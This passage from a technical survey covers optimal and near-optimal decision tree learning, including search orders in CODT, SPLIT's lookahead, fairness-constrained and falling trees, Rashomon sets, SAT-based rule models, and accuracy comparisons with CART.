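Chaouki, Read and Bifet (2024), in *Branches*, treat finding an optimal sparse decision tree as an AND-OR search. Their algorithm, also called Branches, chooses one question at an OR node and then, at an AND node, solves the subproblems for both groups that the question creates. It works on the option with the most promising bound, and it accepts features with several categories without converting them to yes-or-no form. They report that it needed far fewer iterations than its competitors and ran faster, even though it is written in Python and the others in C++.

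If a user stops the search early, the result depends on its anytime performance, which is how good the best tree found so far is at each moment. Depth-first search has poor anytime performance because it perfects the left side of a tree before it improves the right. *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (Kiossou, Schaus and Nijssen, 2026) introduces CA-ConTree, a version of ConTree that starts its search close to the greedy tree. It ranks features and thresholds by the Gini index, first follows the top-ranked choices, and then allows one departure from them, then two, and so on.

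An exact algorithm that runs out of time can produce much less accurate trees than a greedy one. For example, on the Dry Bean dataset at depth six, with ten minutes per run, ConTree's trees had 58.2% test accuracy, compared with 89.7% for C4.5, a greedy method, and 90.8% for CA-ConTree.

Each of these teams wrote its own program, so it was hard to tell whether a speedup came from the search order or from better code. Van der Linden, van den Bos and Demirović (2026), in *Search Strategies for Optimal Classification and Regression Trees*, put 18 search orders into one program, CODT. The orders differ only in which question the program works on next, which side of a split it turns to, and which threshold it tries within an interval. They ran them on 16 classification datasets and nine regression datasets, where the tree predicts a number. They repeated each run five times, with a limit of 15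 minutes and 32 GB of memory per run.

The fastest order for finishing the proof was a best-first one that starts with small groups of examples and low lower bounds. Small groups are quick to solve, and their results tighten the bounds higher up. GOSDT's order, which prefers large groups, was among the slowest. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that it may suit the coarser features its inventors designed it for.

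The best order for good early results was a depth-first one that always turns to whichever side of a split has had less work. The idea comes from Blossom, a 2023 algorithm. From depth five on, this order was significantly better than the others, and it became CODT's default.

With this order, CODT was 110 times faster than Quant-BnB at depth three for classification and 40 times faster for regression. The team's detailed classification results give a lower average ratio of about 60. CODT also ran on several processor threads while Quant-BnB used one, so the search order does not account for the whole difference. A few of the running times, in seconds, show how CODT compares with ConTree:

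| Dataset | Rows | Depth | Quant-BnB | ConTree | CODT, one thread | CODT, several threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 245,057 | 3 | 284 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| Eeg | 14,980 | 3 | over 900 | 148 | 155 | 24 |
| Page | 5,473 | 3 | 627 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Page | 5,473 | 4 | not run | 633 | over 900 | 727 |

On one thread, ConTree is usually slightly faster than CODT, but CODT has better anytime performance at depth five and beyond. CA-ConTree finds good trees early but did not complete any optimality proofs within 15 minutes, even on a small dataset that the other two solve at depth three in milliseconds.

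GOSDT and Branches performed worst. With one binary feature per threshold, GOSDT ran out of memory on every dataset at depth three and solved only three datasets at depth two. Branches ran out of memory on every dataset at depth two. On samples of 100 rows, both finished but were several orders of magnitude slower than CODT. The test put both at a disadvantage, since their users would normally reduce the number of thresholds first. It also set the penalty for extra leaves to zero, which disables several bounds that GOSDT relies on.

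These runs also show what exact search can solve as of 2026. CODT solved all 16 classification datasets at depth three, taking at most 36 seconds on each. At depth four it timed out on about half of them, and at greater depths almost every dataset timed out under every search order. The number of rows matters less than one might expect. CODT solved Skin at depth four in under four minutes, although it has 245,057 rows, with only three features and 765 thresholds.

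### Searching fully only near the root

*Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* introduces SPLIT, an algorithm that gives up a proof of optimality in exchange for speed. The paper observes that the questions near the leaves of near-optimal trees tend to be the ones a greedy method would choose. SPLIT therefore tries all combinations of questions down to a chosen lookahead depth and assumes that a greedy method will finish each tree from there. After choosing the top of the tree, it replaces the greedy subtrees with optimal ones.

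With a depth limit of five and a lookahead of two, the running time grows with the cube of the number of features, while the worst-case time for a full search grows with the fifth power. A variant called LicketySPLIT looks ahead one level, fixes the first question and repeats the procedure in each branch, so its running time grows with the square of the number of features.

On bike rental data from Washington, SPLIT took about ten seconds and LicketySPLIT about one, compared with about 1,000 for GOSDT. SPLIT and LicketySPLIT had penalized test losses similar to GOSDT's across the datasets. SPLIT could be slower than GOSDT for very sparse trees, though all three took only about a second in those cases. The experiments used thresholds guessed from an ensemble, so SPLIT's trees can also miss thresholds that the guessing removed.

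SPLIT's objective on the training data is never worse than that of a purely greedy tree built under the same limits, and on some data SPLIT's tree is nearly perfect while the greedy tree is barely better than chance. SPLIT is not guaranteed to come close to the optimum. Suppose ten patients take each of the eight possible combinations of three drugs, and patients recover exactly when they took an odd number of drugs. In each group that recovered, six of the ten patients are under 50, compared with four of ten in the other groups.

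With λ = 0.05, a depth limit of three and a lookahead of one, SPLIT splits on age first, because splitting first on any one drug does not help when the rest of the tree is built greedily. The two remaining levels are too few to split on all three drugs, so the final tree has two leaves, 32 errors and an objective of 0.50. The tree that splits on all three drugs has eight leaves, no errors and an objective of 0.40.

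## Constraints, decision sets and the gain over greedy trees, 2021–2026

Dynamic programming is fast because it solves each subtree separately, and a constraint on the whole tree can make that impossible. Suppose a hospital uses a tree to allocate places in a rehabilitation program, and men and women must get places at nearly the same rate (demographic parity). The first question splits 40 men and 40 women into two groups, each with 20 men and 20 women. Ten men and four women get a place in the left group, and four men and ten women get one in the right group. Neither group meets the condition alone, but the whole tree does, because it gives places to 14 men and 14 women. An algorithm that kept only the most accurate left subtree, or only left subtrees that are fair on their own, could miss the best fair tree.

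### What dynamic programming can still handle

In a MIP formulation, a researcher can write demographic parity as a linear constraint for the solver to enforce, but GOSDT accepts no such constraints. Van der Linden, de Weerdt and Demirović (2023), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Optimal Decision Trees using Dynamic Programming*, worked out exactly when an algorithm can optimize subtrees separately. The cost of a leaf or split must depend only on the examples that reach it and the tests on the path to it. Replacing a subtree with a better one must always improve the whole tree. Finally, no optimal tree may contain a subtree that violates the constraint.

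Demographic parity seems to fail the last condition, since the right half of a tree can offset an imbalance in the left. The researchers get around this by restating parity as limits on two running totals. The first adds the share of all men who get a place to the share of all women who don't. It equals 1 when men and women get places at the same rate, and keeping it below 1 + δ ensures that the men's rate exceeds the women's by at most δ. The second swaps men and women. No leaf can lower either total, so a subtree that exceeds a limit cannot be part of a fair tree. In the example, the left half adds 10/40 + 16/40 = 0.65 to the first total and the right half adds 4/40 + 10/40 = 0.35, bringing it to exactly 1.

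The STreeD algorithm stores several solutions for each subproblem. It drops a subtree only if another one is at least as good on errors and on both totals. The same approach works for the F-score, for which GOSDT had to give up dynamic programming. STreeD tracks false positives and false negatives separately and picks the tree with the best F-score at the end.

On 12 datasets, with trees of up to three levels and a permitted difference of one percentage point, STreeD was several orders of magnitude faster than two MIP methods. A dynamic programming algorithm designed only for fairness was slightly faster than STreeD. STreeD's flexibility slows it only a little on ordinary accuracy problems, where MurTree was 1.25 times faster. Like MurTree, STreeD requires yes-or-no features.

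MIP can handle some problems that nobody knows how to split into subtrees. One is learning a tree used to choose a series of actions, where each action changes the situations that come later. But MIP requires linear formulas, which rules out the F-score. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, report solver speedups of three to six orders of magnitude since the early 2000s, partly from better hardware. Even so, MIP and SAT methods for trees often do not scale beyond a few hundred examples, according to van der Linden's doctoral dissertation, *Optimal Decision Trees* (2026).

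### Falling trees

In 2015, Fulton Wang and Cynthia Rudin introduced falling rule lists, in which the risk decreases from rule to rule. Chaofan Chen and Rudin published a faster algorithm in 2018. Both methods relied on random sampling, so neither came with a proof that its list was the best. They also built their lists from rules collected in advance, which are usually too numerous for an exact search.

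Babbar, Boner and colleagues (2026), in *Falling Trees*, extended the constraint to trees. The risk at a leaf is the share of its training examples that had the outcome, such as death. Whenever a question leads to a leaf on one side and to further questions on the other, the leaf must have at least as high a risk as every leaf on the other side. Here is an invented example for intensive care:

```
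on a ventilator?
   yes -> 60% died
   no  -> over 75?
             yes -> kidney failure?       yes -> 45% died

no  -> 20% died
             no  -> low blood pressure?   yes -> 30% died

no  ->  5% died
```

The 60% leaf has to come before everything below it, so the staff can identify the most urgent patients with one question. The age question has further questions on both sides, so the constraint sets no order between its two branches.

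Their algorithm, GRAVITree, minimizes

$$\text{training error} + \mu\, H(T),$$

where H(T) is the number of questions in tree T that have further questions on both sides. The example has H = 1 because of the age question. A tree with H = 0 is a rule list with one condition per rule. Each such branching costs μ. The formula has no penalty for leaves, so the user keeps the tree small by limiting its depth and setting a minimum number of examples per leaf.

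The constraint links the two sides of a split, because a leaf on one side caps the risk on the other. GRAVITree solves the higher-risk side first. If the best solution there is a leaf, it tries both that leaf, which caps the other side, and the best subtree that splits further, which imposes no cap. The constraint also narrows the search. If half the patients in a group died, at least one leaf below that group must have a risk of 50% or more, so under a 40% cap the algorithm can discard the split that created the group.

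A stored answer is valid only for a particular cap. GRAVITree rounds the caps to reuse more answers, so it may miss the optimum by a small amount. Every tree it returns still satisfies the constraint.

Babbar and colleagues compared these trees with ordinary sparse trees from an algorithm called TreeFARMS. Both algorithms return all the trees that come close to the optimum, and the figures are averages over those trees. A positive is an example with the outcome that the model is meant to predict:

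| Dataset | Test error, falling / ordinary | Positives missed, falling / ordinary | Questions per positive, falling / ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 22.3% / 20.3% | 19.8% / 23.7% | 2.70 / 3.26 |
| Restaurant coupons | 29.8% / 31.6% | 25.0% / 28.5% | 1.65 / 2.31 |
| Mushroom | 3.0% / 0.7% | 3.4% / 1.4% | 2.51 / 3.63 |
| Adult (income) | 20.4% / 22.7% | 20.6% / 17.7% | 3.39 / 2.94 |
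| NIJ (recidivism) | 30.5% / 30.4% | 12.6% / 15.4% | 2.79 / 2.27 |

Falling trees needed fewer questions per positive on 16 of 22 datasets, but had higher test error on 15. They missed fewer positives on 12 and more on 9. The two algorithms penalize different things, so some of these differences may come from the settings rather than the constraint.

With μ = 1, GRAVITree in effect returns only falling rule lists. The trees had lower test error than the lists on 18 of 21 datasets, though the lists usually needed fewer questions to reach the positives.

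The team also predicted deaths in intensive care, using a sample with equal numbers of patients who died and survived. On the test data, a falling rule list was 66% accurate and a tree with two branchings was 71% accurate. XGBoost, a boosted ensemble, reached 73% on the same yes-or-no features and 78% on the original numeric values. Binarization thus lowered XGBoost's accuracy by 5 percentage points, more than its 2-point lead over the best falling tree on the yes-or-no features.

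### Many good trees instead of one

In *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022) argue that it makes little sense for machine learning to offer only one "optimal" model. For example, a doctor may object to a tree because it depends on an expensive test. If the program returns one tree at a time, someone has to add a constraint and run the program again, and the next tree may also be unacceptable. The Rashomon set contains every model within a chosen tolerance of the best, so the doctor can pick another tree from it.

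TreeFARMS was the first algorithm to list the complete Rashomon set of sparse trees on real datasets. Like branch and bound, it prunes using lower bounds, but with a looser cutoff. If the best objective is 0.20 and the user accepts anything up to 0.21, the algorithm discards a family of trees only when its bound is above 0.21. The full set shows whether a feature is essential or whether many equally good trees omit it.

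The size of the set varies greatly by dataset. GRAVITree found about 1,250 falling trees on average for the COMPAS data but only one for the Adult data. Other groups have computed Rashomon sets for rule lists and decision sets. Van der Linden's dissertation describes a method that lists near-optimal trees from best to worst, so the user can stop at any time. It is at least ten times faster than the previous best method.

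Rudin and colleagues wrote in 2021 that users might accept a slightly suboptimal model if it was more useful. An exact search lets them see how far that model is from the optimum.

### Decision sets and lists with SAT

Decision sets appeal to people who want short explanations, because one rule is enough to explain a "yes". In a rule list, fully explaining the third rule's prediction also requires saying that the first two rules did not apply.

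Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2020), in *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT*, minimize the total number of literals, which are single conditions such as "drug A" or "not drug B". Earlier exact methods first minimized the number of rules, then shortened them. Those methods would select two rules of six conditions each over three rules of two conditions each, even though the second set is half as long.

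To use a SAT solver, the researcher creates true-or-false variables that represent which literal goes in which place. The clauses then require that every positive example satisfy some rule and that no negative example satisfy any. The solver can test one size at a time. In the earlier example of 80 patients, where each drug works alone but not with the other, it finds no solution with three literals. With four, it finds the rules "drug A and not drug B" and "drug B and not drug A". Since three literals were not enough, this set is as short as possible.

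Real data usually contain contradictions and noise, so a decision set that classifies every example correctly may not exist or may be very long. MaxSAT handles this by allowing some errors while penalizing both errors and literals. Yu and colleagues report that their sets were almost as accurate as those of the best heuristic methods and far more concise.

*Optimal Decision Lists using SAT* (2020) does the same for rule lists. Specialized algorithms for sparse lists scaled considerably better, but their lists were less accurate, probably because they count whole rules instead of literals. Decision sets were preferable to lists in size and explanation length among models that made no training errors, but lists were preferable among sparse models that allowed some errors.

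### How much accuracy optimal trees gain

Researchers have disagreed about whether optimal trees predict better than greedy ones. Bertsimas and Dunn reported in 2017 that optimal trees were one to two percentage points more accurate than CART on new data. Zharmagambetov and colleagues found in 2021 that CART often did better. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) attributes the contradiction mainly to the size of the trees. In the 2021 comparison, CART could grow trees up to 30 levels deep, while OCT's optimal trees had at most four levels and GOSDT's averaged no more than 3.4 leaves on any dataset.

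A larger comparison covered 109 two-class datasets with 250 to 100,000 rows. Optimal trees and CART received the same yes-or-no features, with ten thresholds for each numeric column, and cross-validation was used to tune tree size for both. At the same depth limit, optimal trees were more accurate than CART on test data by 1.3 percentage points at depth three, 1.6 at depth four and 1.7 at depth five. CART without a depth limit was slightly more accurate than optimal trees of depth five, but its trees were five times larger.

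Someone who doesn't care about a tree's size therefore has little reason to compute an optimal one, and could get better accuracy from a random forest. Optimal trees benefit people who need a small tree. Optimal trees had significantly lower test error than CART when averaged over every size limit from one to 16 leaves.

The experiments also tested three common beliefs about optimal trees.

Optimal trees overfit more than greedy trees only when they were not tuned. Untuned optimal trees did worse than depth-limited CART on small samples, which fits what Verwer and Zhang found with BinOCT. With tuning, optimal trees did better than CART and were also less affected by noisy labels.

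**The difference in accuracy disappears with more data if CART can grow a larger tree.** On data generated from random trees with eight leaves, CART and the optimal method both reached 100% test accuracy with more than 1,000 training examples, but CART needed 11 leaves. CART limited to the true depth of three stayed at 98% however much training data it had, because more data only reinforced the same greedy choices. On a dataset of electricity prices with 10,000 training rows, an optimal tree with eight leaves was about as accurate as a CART tree with more than 100.

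Optimal trees that minimized the Gini index were significantly less accurate on test data than those that minimized errors. Greedy methods such as CART need an index like this because a useful split often leaves the error count unchanged. Suppose 30 of 100 patients recovered, and a split creates two groups of 50 with 6 and 24 recoveries. Predicting "no recovery" in both groups still makes 30 errors, but the average Gini index falls from 0.42 to 0.36, so CART can identify the split as useful. An exact search doesn't need the index because it also considers the later splits.

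These results cover two-class problems with at most 50 original features, eight of them numeric. A smaller experiment with all the numeric thresholds gave similar results.

### Are greedy trees good enough?

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) conclude in *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* that new search algorithms will struggle to beat greedy ones consistently, citing Hu and colleagues' finding that greedy trees are often optimal or nearly so. An accuracy gap of one to two percentage points on 109 datasets is compatible with "nearly optimal", and SPLIT's results suggest that much of a good tree can be built greedily. Whether the gap matters depends on the use. For 10,000 patients, a gain of 1.7 points would mean 170 fewer wrong predictions.

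Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez's system, FLARE, adds up points from many weighted rules instead of letting one rule or leaf decide. On 42 datasets, it beat the other rule learners they tested by 7.7 to 12.4 points of macro-F1, the average F-score across classes. That is much more than optimal search adds to a tree, but the comparison is between different kinds of models. A person can follow a small tree by answering a few questions, whereas FLARE uses dozens of rules to make a prediction for one person in the researchers' own example.

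### What theory guarantees

An optimal tree is optimal on the training data, which does not by itself say anything about new patients. Xu, Ghosh and Tan (2026), in *On the Statistical Optimality of Optimal Decision Trees*, prove limits on how much worse it can be. Let the excess error of a model be the difference between its error rate on new data and that of the best possible predictor of any kind. For a tree with at most L leaves that minimizes training errors on n examples with d features, one version of their result is

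$$\text{excess error}\ \le\ 3\left[E_L + C\left(\frac{L\log(nd)+u}{n}\right)^{a}\right]$$

with probability at least $1-e^{-u}$. Here $E_L$ is the lowest excess error that any tree with L leaves could achieve, even with unlimited data. The second term is the price of learning from a finite sample. The exponent a is 1/2 in the worst case and approaches 1 when few patients have nearly even odds.

More leaves reduce $E_L$ but raise the second term. Extra features raise it much less, because there are at most $(nd)^L$ ways to divide the data with L leaves, and only the logarithm of that number enters the bound. With 10,000 examples, doubling the features from 20 to 40 raises L log(nd) by about 6%, while doubling the leaves doubles it.

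The usual penalty is λ for each leaf. For classification, Xu and colleagues get their best theoretical guarantees with a penalty of $\lambda L^{\theta}$, where L is the number of leaves and θ lies between 1/2 and 1. A θ near 1, which approximates the usual penalty, suits data with almost no noise. On noisier data, each additional leaf should add less to the penalty than the one before.

The constant C is unknown, so a hospital cannot use the formula to calculate the accuracy of its own tree. The theorems also apply only to exact optimization over all observed thresholds. They don't prove that greedy trees do worse, because CART's sequence of greedy choices makes it very hard to analyze.

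### What counting leaves leaves out

In nearly all these results, smaller models count as more interpretable. Vidal and Ferry call simplicity a widely used and practical proxy for transparency. Rudin and colleagues regard sparsity as one component of interpretability, and say the right definition of interpretability depends on the field. A doctor, for example, may also want predicted risk to rise with age, or want the model to use only measurements available at admission.

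Even size depends on what one counts. For the 80 patients, the decision set looks simpler because it has two rules, while the rule list has three besides the final "else", but both have four literals. The number of leaves also doesn't measure how many questions a typical patient has to answer, since a lopsided tree can have many leaves and still classify most patients after two questions. Babbar and colleagues therefore measured the number of questions separately.

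These comparisons measured the size and accuracy of models, not how well people understood them. Babbar and colleagues cite Warren, Byrne and Keane (2023) as evidence that users find yes-or-no features more intuitive. If that holds for trees, binarization may make a model easier to read even where it lowers accuracy, and counting leaves would not measure either effect.
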